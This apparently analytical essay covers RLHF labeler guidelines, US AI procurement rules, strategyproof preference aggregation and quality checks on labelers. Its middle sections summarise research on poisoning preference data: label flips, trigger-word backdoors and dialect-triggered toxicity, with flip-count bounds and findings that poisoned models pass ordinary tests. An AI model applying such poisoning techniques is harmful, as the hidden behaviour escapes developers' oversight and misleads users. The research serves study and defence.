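Unlike xAI's instructions, Apple's changes call topics sensitive without naming a side, but they can still affect which answers labelers prefer. Labelers who are told to take care with a subject will probably favour cautious answers, and the reward model will learn to score caution highly on that subject. This could make the model more even-handed about diversity programmes, where people disagree about values. But applying the same "sensitive" label to vaccines could reward hedging about well-established facts, which would make answers look balanced but less accurate.

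If the older version presented diversity and equity as essential values, it had a political slant too. Readers who agree with those values may see only the revision as political, but the swap test would apply to both versions.

Published research contains milder examples. Coyne quotes rules that Google DeepMind gave its labelers in 2022, including "Do not offer financial advice". Such a rule is politically neutral, and two labelers who disagree about taxes could apply it the same way. Developers can write guidelines like this for many kinds of harm, but it is much harder to define "woke ideology" so that labelers with different politics would recognise it consistently.

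### Governments as clients

A government that buys AI can put pressure on labeling guidelines without speaking to a labeler. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

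The exception amounts to a disclosure test. On a plain reading, the rule would apply equally to a developer that secretly told labelers to reward progressive answers and one that secretly told them to penalise such answers. The order's example is less even-handed. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's warning against "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order gives no conservative example in that passage. The official guidance on carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the principle without the reference to DEI.

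Vought's memo came from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report violations. They can also request details of system prompts, filters, bias tests and any steps in training that affect factual accuracy. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

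Labeler guidelines are not on either list, but an agency could ask for them because Vought presents the longer list as examples. That list includes any training or development outside the United States, so an agency might learn that a developer used labelers in Kenya or Spain, but not what those labelers were told to prefer. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves. A seller's own tests can show how a model answers political questions, but an agency that sees only the results can't tell whether a slant came from labels, a prompt or the original training text.

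Agencies have since turned the memo into purchasing rules, but unevenly. The Department of Energy made it mandatory department-wide in May 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, began with a strict draft. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for separating ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The draft also let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks. Under such a rule, the government could treat a company's tests of its own model for racial bias as ideological.

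The GSA cut most of this language after two rounds of public comment, and the final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), contractors must make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". xAI's tutors also had to apply an undefined term, "woke ideology", but here the person applying the term can affect a federal contract.

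The Pentagon issued its own templates the following day. Harper reports that they contain standard wording for requesting documents from sellers and enforcing the principles in contracts, and that each part of the department can adapt this wording to the purchase. Vought's memo will expire in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

These rules give developers a reason to avoid answers that an official might call ideological, and one way to do that is to rewrite labeler guidelines. Because developers often sell the same model to everyone, private users could receive the government's version too. This effect is still a prediction, since Apple's revision came four months before the order and neither Vought's memo nor the reporting on the later rules documents a developer that changed its guidelines in response.

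Even strict enforcement might miss such a change. China has a standard for labelling work itself, whereas the American rules mainly concern the finished model and its seller. The GSA clause covers subcontractors that help develop a model, but only if they handle government data under the contract, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. A vendor that labelled training data a year before the sale would normally not have handled government data under the contract, so the clause would probably not cover the vendor or the guidelines its labelers followed.

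## How far can dishonest labels move a model?

Labelers who care how a model turns out can sometimes get their way by exaggerating. Suppose three labelers rate how blunt a chatbot should be, and their true preferences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who takes the mean will aim for 0.4. If the third labeler reports 1.2 instead, the mean rises to 0.6, which is what that labeler wanted. The first labeler could then bring the mean down to 0.2 by reporting −1.0, and the result would depend on which of them was willing to exaggerate more.

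The median would have stayed at 0.4. The third labeler can change it only by reporting a value below 0.4, which would make the chatbot less blunt when they want it blunter. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, and the median is strategyproof for a single trait like this one.

Labelers who compare pairs of responses can exaggerate by choosing one side more consistently than they honestly would, even though they can't enter an extreme score. Someone who prefers the blunt answer 60% of the time has a fitted reward gap of about 0.41. If they choose it 95% of the time, the gap becomes 2.94, about seven times as large. This matters most when a developer estimates each labeler's preferences separately and then averages them. If the developer pools all the labels first, one labeler in 40 who exaggerates this much raises the share of labels favoring the blunt answer by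 less than one percentage point.

When comparisons are pooled, labelers can also make their preferred answer win by lying only about the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that training on pooled comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for every comparison it wins. Suppose five labelers compare three answers. Three rank them B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, B, C. If everyone is honest, B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none. But if the two who prefer A mark C as better than B, B drops to six and A comes first with seven.

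An and Du list strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. One way to measure the risk is to compute the most a participant could gain by lying. They warn that this measure can understate the risk in automated auctions, because a computer search may miss the most profitable lie.

### What does it cost to make honesty pay?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who wants to maximise labelers' average satisfaction with the model. It proves that labelers can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can reduce average satisfaction almost to zero when nearly the maximum was attainable. In the example used in the proof, a labeler who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.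 The algorithm then satisfies this invented preference, which leaves the other labelers less satisfied.

This is a worst case, not an estimate of the damage in a typical project. To cause it, a labeler would have to understand the training method well enough to choose false labels that work. The result applies when the developer wants the model to reflect labelers' own preferences. If labelers are only supposed to apply the client's judgment, the developer has no reason to average their preferences.

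Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best attainable average satisfaction, or 2.5% for a pool of 40. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule works badly when all the other labelers want the opposite, and the second when nobody likes either option.

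The researchers avoid this result by adding an assumption. Their method estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median for each trait, and picks the model that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. The most a labeler can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of traits and $n$ is the number of labels from each labeler. The factor $\kappa$ is smaller when the labeler's pairs cover more of the ways the model could behave. Labelers can't influence it, because it depends on which pairs they receive and not on how they label them. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many labels from everybody.

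The added assumption is that the developer can adjust each trait independently. Real traits are often linked; for example, a shorter answer usually leaves something out. The median can also differ from the average that the developer wanted to maximise, and this part of the error shrinks only as the number of labelers grows. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the method would perform on a language model.

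### How many labels would a saboteur have to flip?

A labeler who flips labels indiscriminately has little effect on the model. If one of 40 equally productive labelers always marked the worse answer as better, 2.5% of the labels would be wrong. In the rent control example, the share preferring the balanced answer would fall from 70% to 69%, and the fitted gap from 0.85 to 0.80. A saboteur who wants a particular result has to choose flips that push the model in one direction.

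Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how much each flip can contribute. They analysed DPO for log-linear models, a simplified kind of model that describes each answer by a list of numbers, its features, and learns a weight for each. During training, every label pushes on the weights. The gradient records the direction and strength of the push, and training settles where all the pushes cancel. Yang and colleagues proved that flipping a label changes its gradient by

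$$\Delta g = o\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x,A)-\psi(x,B)\big)$$

where $\psi$ stands for an answer's features and $o$ is 1 if the original label favoured A and −1 if it favoured B. The model's current weights do not appear in the formula, so the change is the same at every stage of training.

Flipping a label changes its push on the model by the same amount, whatever the model currently predicts. This is because a label pushes harder when the model gives it a lower probability. Suppose the honest label favours an answer that the model gives a 90% chance of winning. The honest label pushes with a strength of 0.1, and a flipped label would push the other way with a strength of 0.9, a total change of 1. If the model gives that answer a 50% chance, each label pushes with a strength of 0.5, and the total change is again 1. A flipped label pushes hardest when the model gives it a low probability, but the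 honest label it replaces would then have pushed very little.

To get a chosen model, the saboteur's flips have to cancel $g$, the gradient of the honest training loss at that model. It measures how strongly honest training would pull the weights away from the saboteur's goal. The features are scaled so that one flip contributes at most $2\beta$, which gives a minimum number of flips:

$$\text{flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

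If $g$ has length 20 and $\beta=0.1$, the saboteur needs at least 100 flips. Lowering $\beta$ weakens each flip, but this is not a reliable defence because $g$ also depends on $\beta$ and may shrink with it.

A hundred flips would be enough only if every one pushed the model in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues also derived a minimum number of flips, which depends on how similar their directions are. If all the flips pushed at right angles to each other, the saboteur in this example would need at least 10,000. If the similarity between any two was at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same or exactly opposite directions, the minimum would be 312. Some goals can't be reached with any set of flips. A narrow goal is probably easier to reach than a general change of character, because pairs on one topic tend to resemble each other.

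The researchers tested their methods on real preference data, but with targets they knew were reachable. In one test, they chose seven labels to flip among 50 pairs and used the model trained on the flipped labels as the target. Their algorithms found the same seven labels, and the retrained model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained version as from the target. This shows that a computer can find a successful set of flips in a small dataset when one exists, but not that a saboteur could make a model oppose rent control. The theorem is also exact only for log-linear models, because the effect of a flip generally changes as a full neural network trains.

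Kusaka and colleagues found that manipulation takes fewer flipped labels when a reward model has few features compared with the number of training pairs. If a reward model's only feature is answer length, for example, flipping a label on a recipe has the same effect as flipping one on a legal question, provided the answers in both pairs differ in length by the same amount. Many different sets of flips therefore have the same total effect, and an attacker can choose a smaller one. Extra features make the pairs more distinct, so fewer sets of flips are interchangeable.

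The experiments started with an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels and tested whether an equivalent attack could use fewer flips. The number of flips fell by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000. It did not fall on a dataset of fewer than 4,000 pairs, where some of the models had more features than there were pairs. Even the largest reduction left more than 5,000 labels to flip. Using fewer flips could also weaken the attack, as when one model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55% longer. The calculations assume that the attacker knows the labels and the reward model's features.

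### What have the experiments shown?

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 showed that corrupting a few per cent of preference data can change a model's behaviour while its results on ordinary tests stay almost normal. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker added a secret word to some prompts and made the labels favour the harmful answer. This creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Corrupting 0.5% of the data reduced a reward model's accuracy on pairs containing the secret word from 73% to 42%, which means it scored the wrong answer higher more often than the right one. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall.

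Increasing the corrupted share from 0.5% to 5% lowered accuracy on triggered pairs only to 28%, so most of the drop came from the first 0.5%. But these figures are for the reward model, and a language model trained on its scores may not change as much. Most labelers who only compare answers couldn't carry out this attack, because they can't add a word to the prompt.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested an attacker who could only flip labels and wanted to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on it, and used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Average answer length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or word fragments). When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs where the shorter answer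 had won, length rose only to 74.

The selected flips reduced safety less than the random ones did. An automatic classifier rated 7.4% of answers harmful for the model trained on honest labels, compared with 9.9% after the selected flips and 13.7% after the random ones. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell by only one percentage point. A developer who tested only for safety could easily have missed the change in length.

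Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison, *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one part of the study, they altered 3% of a preference dataset so that the model would mention a particular subject, such as Starbucks or Donald Trump, whenever a question ended with a certain everyday phrase. Averaged over four subjects, the increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point for one model to about 82 for another. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost the same as honestly trained ones.

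Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. The average increase was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 12 points for the 13-billion version, but among the Qwen 2.5 models, the 14-billion version was far more vulnerable than the smallest one. The effect also varied by subject. The smaller Llama mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4. A result for one model and one goal is therefore a poor guide to another. Fu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the winning answers to include the subject, which a labeler who can only choose between answers could not do.

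More recent work distinguishes more clearly between learning a preference and acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% corrupted pairs to give two models a negative attitude to AI when a prompt touched on the subject. The training changed which answers the models assigned higher probability. Both also expressed the planted attitude more often in new answers, but this effect was only partial. Both models still improved on a standard test of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the corrupted training looked successful by that measure.

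Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, flipped the labels on a small share of about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They chose which pairs to flip by examining which internal features of a reward model related to safety. New reward models trained on the altered data scored much worse at recognising safe answers but almost as well on ordinary chat. The study again tested only reward models, but it shows that damage can be confined to one ability.

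Labelers who write demonstrations can change a model more with fewer examples, because they control the text itself. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American English with toxic, stereotyped replies and added these to ordinary demonstrations. When about 1% of the examples were poisoned, or roughly 40 in their smaller dataset, a one-billion-parameter model gave markedly more toxic replies to prompts in that dialect. Its replies to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in a model three times the size. The dialect itself was the trigger, so the data contained no strange trigger word.

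### Can users do it with their feedback?

Users who rate a chatbot's answers can also try to manipulate it, and they are not hired or screened. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated an attacker who could write prompts and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but could not write the model's answers. The attacker used prompts that made the model state a falsehood some of the time, and gave those answers a thumbs-up. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker.

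The researchers first tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When it had to choose between two statements about the animal, it picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. General test scores barely changed. But when the model was asked open questions, such as what the animal was, its answers reflected its earlier training. Even with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood.

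The attack was much more effective at changing how the model wrote code. After training on the same mix of 200 hostile and 1,800 ordinary ratings, the model switched off a check that protects internet connections in 60% of its answers to open coding tasks. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. This is plausible, since the insecure code was a familiar shortcut and the animal did not exist.

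Restricting users to ratings gave some protection. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its answers to open questions. The training method probably mattered too. Most experiments used an algorithm designed for single ratings. With DPO, the falsehood appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to their main results, but 11% is far below 65%.

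The researchers could not test the safeguards that commercial developers may use, such as filtering suspicious prompts or limiting how much any one user contributes. They contacted major providers about the weakness. The GPT-4o update had already shown that ratings can influence a model used by the public, although those users were presumably rating honestly.

### Does the number of bad labels matter, or their share?

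Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of hostile and ordinary feedback separately. In the fake-news experiment, the model still made the false choice 73% of the time when 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. They concluded that success depends mainly on the number of hostile ratings, not on their share. If that held generally, collecting more data would offer a developer little protection.

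Theory seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new pairs to an existing dataset. For RLHF with single answers, they proved that the smallest successful number of added pairs is at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega\|^2+2\bar n\|\omega\|}{0.278}$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of existing pairs, $\omega$ is the set of reward weights the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The number grows in proportion to the dataset. If $\omega$ has length 1 and the penalty is negligible, 10,000 existing pairs give a limit of about 72,000 added pairs, seven times as many as the honest ones.

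However, while this number is always enough, an attacker might succeed with far fewer pairs. The theorem doesn't establish that an attacker needs to add pairs in proportion to the dataset, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also proved a minimum number of pairs, but it falls as the dataset grows until it no longer sets any limit. They also assumed an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas the attacker in the feedback experiments wants to change one belief or habit.

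The number of dishonest labels an attacker needs also depends on how many honest labels cover the same topic. Suppose a dataset has 50 pairs about rent control, and honest labelers prefer the balanced answer in 35 of them. An attacker who adds 21 pairs favouring the other answer gives it a majority of 36 to 35. Adding thousands of honest labels on recipes and computer code doesn't change that number. But if the dataset has 500 honest pairs on rent control, split in the same proportion, the attacker needs 201.

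In the fake-news experiment, the ordinary ratings came from a general-purpose dataset and probably contained little about the invented headlines, which would explain why adding more of them did so little to correct the falsehood. Backdoors are similar, because the secret word that triggers one hardly ever appears in honest data. Experiments that raise the corrupted share of a fixed-size dataset can't show whether the number of corrupted examples or their share matters, since both increase together.

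More data therefore helps mainly when it covers the subject under attack. Only about 2.3% of the documents in OLMo 3's DPO data leaned left or right, so a saboteur with a political goal might have few honest labels to outnumber.

### What the simulated attackers knew, and whether anyone has done this

The attackers in these studies mostly had far more knowledge or control than a single labeler.

| Study | What the attacker could change | What the attacker knew or had access to |
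|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset and a reward model trained on honest labels |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset and the reward model's features |
| Yang and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset, the model's features and the training method |
| Shi and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset and the inside of a reward model |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and labels | Part of the dataset and a language model to rewrite answers |
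| Nika and colleagues | New pairs | Everything about the training set-up |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | Ordinary use of the chatbot |

A real labeler sees only the pairs they are assigned, so they can't search the dataset for the most useful labels to flip. If an attack requires flips on 5% of a dataset, a labeler who flips one in five of their pairs would have to label a quarter of the dataset. If 0.5% were enough, they would need to label a fortieth, which is about what an average member of InstructGPT's team of 40 contributed. One person could therefore matter in a small project, but the same attack on a project with thousands of labelers would require many accomplices or accounts.

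Even then, the flips would probably be less effective than in the laboratory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, random flips lengthened answers less than half as much as selected ones. Most of the experiments also used standard training methods, but some other methods are designed to tolerate flipped labels.

The assumptions are more realistic for someone who handles the whole dataset. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform whose operator finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels before training the reward model. An employee of a vendor or client with access to the finished data could do the same without having to pass a labeler's screening test or work with accomplices.

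None of these studies documents anyone changing a publicly available model by deliberately corrupting preference labels. The closest evidence comes from a contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training. The account leaves out which model was involved, how many labels the contractor corrupted and whether the model changed. It also describes indiscriminate sabotage, which usually has little effect. A successful targeted attack could be hard to recognise, because in several of the experiments models trained on corrupted labels did almost as well on ordinary tests as models trained on honest ones.

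## Can checks on individual labelers catch careless or dishonest work?

A single label doesn't show why the labeler chose it, so vendors and clients judge labelers by patterns across many labels, such as how often they agree with colleagues or correctly answer questions with known answers. These checks catch a good deal of careless work, but they are much weaker against someone who follows a fixed rule or misreports on only a few subjects. Several also penalise honest people for holding unusual views.

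### Gold questions

Gold questions are items with known answers that a client or vendor mixes into ordinary work. Suppose honest labelers get 5% of them wrong and careless labelers 15%, and a vendor removes anyone who makes two or more errors on 20 questions. For a labeler with error rate $e$, the chance of passing is the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one:

$$(1-e)^{20}+20e(1-e)^{19}$$

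This comes to 74% for an honest labeler and 18% for a careless one. The vendor therefore removes about 26% of its honest labelers and keeps 18% of the careless ones. If one labeler in ten is careless, about three-quarters of the people it removes are honest.

Under a more lenient rule, with removal at three errors, the vendor would lose only 8% of its honest labelers, but 40% of the careless ones would pass. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of mistake. With 100 questions and removal at ten errors, the vendor loses about 3% of honest labelers and keeps about 6% of careless ones. At 50 cents a label, though, testing each person costs 50 dollars instead of 10.

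A gold question needs an answer that thoughtful people agree on. If they would split evenly on a pair of responses, a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of carelessness. But this requirement excludes the contested pairs on which a politically motivated labeler would misreport. A labeler who is careful with recipes and arithmetic but always favours one side on rent control can get every gold question right.

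Gold questions must also look ordinary, or labelers can work carefully only on those. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose that the client select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and have experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They recommend using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred, because labelers can more easily exploit a small set.

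This method rewards labelers for agreeing with an existing reward model, so if that model overvalues lists or long answers, some of the gold questions may have the same bias unless the experts notice. The selected pairs are also likely to be easy, so a labeler could pass the check while guessing on harder pairs.

To test whether the appearance of gold questions matters, the researchers asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half saw ordinary-looking gold questions, and the others saw the same two with an added line telling them which answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right.

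Participants who passed the ordinary-looking questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points for the ordinary-looking questions and 7 for the added instruction, but there were only 45 people in each half of the experiment, so the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. Those who failed still got most of the other pairs right, so removing them would have discarded far more correct labels than wrong ones.

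### When labelers adjust to the test

In the example with 20 questions, each labeler had a fixed error rate, but real labelers who know how they are tested can choose how hard to work. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a client that pays a bonus to any labeler whose estimated effort on $n$ gold questions reaches a pass mark. If a labeler's effort stayed fixed above the mark, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck would shrink exponentially as the client added questions. But a longer test measures effort more precisely, so a labeler only slightly above the mark is almost sure to pass. Further effort earns nothing, so the labeler cuts back.

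A client who wants effort $\theta$ must therefore set the pass mark $\tau$ just below it. In the simplest version of the model, each gold question gives a noisy score with average $\theta$ and variance 1. With a bonus of $W$, the expected gain from a little more effort is

$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

per unit of effort. The labeler stops where this gain equals the cost of the extra effort. As $n$ grows, the distance between $\theta$ and $\tau$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. The chance that someone working at the intended level misses the bonus then falls only at a rate of order

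$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

If the bonus is about 2.5 times the cost of one more unit of effort, the labeler's chance of missing it is about 4.2% with 20 questions and 1.6% with 100. If the labeler had stayed as far above the mark needed for the bonus with 100 questions as with 20, the chance would have been about 1 in 18,000.

This rate describes the risk to labelers who do what the client wants, not the share of careless labelers who escape detection. The client's loss from being unable to observe effort directly falls at the same rate or faster. The model also assumes that labelers understand the test well enough to choose the most profitable level of effort. Most workers in the American union survey found the standards for keeping their jobs unclear, so they could hardly have made that calculation.

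### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Gold questions cover only a few items, but a client can measure agreement on any item that two people label. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeler kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. If two labelers agree on 80% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.46 if chance agreement was 50%.

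Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common. Suppose 95% of comments are harmless. A labeler who marks every comment harmless agrees with an accurate colleague 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero.

Kappa is good at detecting random clicking when items have clear answers. It is much less useful for detecting labelers who copy the same chatbot or guess what the reviewer wants to see. A low kappa is also hard to interpret, because vague guidelines and difficult items reduce agreement even among careful people.

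### Estimating each labeler's error rate

Kappa compares a labeler with colleagues as if all of those colleagues were equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating the true answers and the labelers' error rates together. Their model has a table for each labeler, called a confusion matrix, that shows how likely that person is to give each answer when the truth is A and when it is B.

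The calculation starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority label on each item. It uses these to estimate every labeler's error rates, then uses the error rates to improve the estimated answers, giving reliable labelers more weight. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Suppose one labeler is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If the accurate labeler chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are

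$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{(0.6/0.4)^2}\approx 8.4$$

so the model overrules the majority.

The model can identify labelers who often guess and those who favor one label. For example, someone who is too quick to call comments harmful will have a high error rate on harmless comments and a low one on harmful comments. Bias is harder to detect in preference pairs because the categories are usually just "the left answer is better" and "the right answer is better". If the order of the answers is random, a labeler's political slant shows up only as a slightly higher overall error rate.

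Dawid and Skene's method also has no outside standard of truth. If most labelers on an item copy the same chatbot or share a slant, the method is likely to treat their view as correct and count the others' disagreement as error.

### Expert reviewers and repeated items

Many clients have an expert relabel a sample of each person's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared this with showing labelers some of the same pairs twice and checking whether they repeat their choices. In their model, a labeler pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

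$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},\qquad \bar c=\mathbb{E}\big[4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)\big]$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attentive labeler prefers A and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. (This $p_e$ is unrelated to the one in kappa.) If both are 0.7, as they might be for the rent control pair, $\bar c$ is only 0.16. A fully attentive labeler then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Distinguishing the two with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take more than 10,000 checked pairs.

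The researchers also calculated how well the best possible test could do, using reward models to estimate people's true preference probabilities. On three of four public datasets, even that test needed roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per person. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week and the client wants a weekly assessment, experts would have to redo a large part of the work. The client could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to check them.

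With repeated items, the chance that a labeler makes the same choice twice is

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ measures how often attentive people change their minds. It no longer matters whether the labeler and the expert have the same taste. With $\delta=0.02$, the value the researchers use in some of their simulations, an attentive labeler repeats 99% of choices and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs repeats 89%. About 60 repeated pairs would be enough to tell them apart.

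However, a $\delta$ as low as 0.02 is optimistic. The ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs again after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were fully attentive, $\delta$ was 0.64, and the test would need about 1,900 repeated pairs. Expert review would then work as well as this test on pairs where opinion splits 80 to 20, and better on pairs where opinion is less divided.

The model also assumes that careless labelers guess at random, so it doesn't account for those who consistently follow a rule, such as picking the longer answer. Reversing the order of the two answers when a comparison is repeated would at least expose someone who always clicks on the left. Removing inconsistent labelers can also change what a dataset measures, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with harm ratings.

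### Bonuses and pay by results

A client can use either kind of check to set pay. Under a binary contract, a labeler who passes gets a fixed bonus and one who fails gets nothing extra. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much the client loses under each contract relative to an ideal case in which the client can observe effort directly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under a binary contract and $1/n$ under a linear one, where $n$ is the number of checks. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the loss by a little more than half under the binary contract and by three-quarters under the linear one. They proved that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

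These rates leave out constants, so they don't determine which contract is better for a particular number of checks. They also depend on labelers disliking risk. A labeler who cared only about average pay would respond to a linear contract the same way no matter how few checks there were.

Careful labelers' pay can depend more on luck when the client pays for agreement with an expert than when it pays for consistency. Suppose a labeler would need 5 dollars more to read a batch properly than to guess. If the client pays for consistency on repeated pairs, and attentive labelers repeat 99% of their choices, careful reading raises the expected score from 50% to 99%, so the client needs to pay only about 10 cents per percentage point. If the client pays for agreement with an expert on pairs like the rent control one, careful reading raises the expected score only to 58%, so each point must be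 worth about 63 cents. With 20 checks, luck would typically move a careful labeler's pay by about 7 dollars under expert agreement and about 23 cents under consistency.

Liu, Cai and colleagues note that the pass mark gives the client more control over labelers' effort than linear pay does. Paying for consistency also rewards labelers who adopt a quick rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

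### Timing records

At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes nearly two and a half minutes. A labeler who submits a choice after 15 seconds has probably not read both. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of checking methods, includes work that classifies workers by how long they take on tasks. It also covers ways to find groups of workers who share answers, such as planting items with known answers or examining who has worked on the same tasks before.

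Short times are better evidence of carelessness than long times are of care, because a labeler may leave a page open without reading it. Timing can also miss outside influence. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions took no less time than those who worked unaided. Where vendors set time limits too short for accurate work, the recorded times partly reflect those limits.

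### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores labelers without known correct answers, by how informative their answers are about other labelers' answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version called correlated agreement. For questions with two possible answers, a labeler gains a point for matching another labeler's answer to the same question, and loses a point if their answer to one question matches the other labeler's answer to a different question.

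The penalty removes the reward for always giving the most common answer. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic. Two perfectly accurate labelers agree on every comment, and their answers to two different comments match 90.5% of the time, so their average score is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Someone who always answers "not toxic" matches an accurate colleague 95% of the time whether they label the same comment or different ones, so their average score is zero.

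Most such methods assume that questions are interchangeable before anyone reads them, which suits comparisons between particular answers poorly. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) instead describes a payment based on three related comparisons. Suppose a labeler prefers answer A to answer B. If A is strong and B is weak, a third answer C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The labeler therefore earns a bonus if a colleague prefers C to B and pays a penalty if another colleague prefers C to A. Under the paper's assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no labeler gains by deviating while the others report honestly. This equilibrium also pays labelers more than any other in which they all behave alike.

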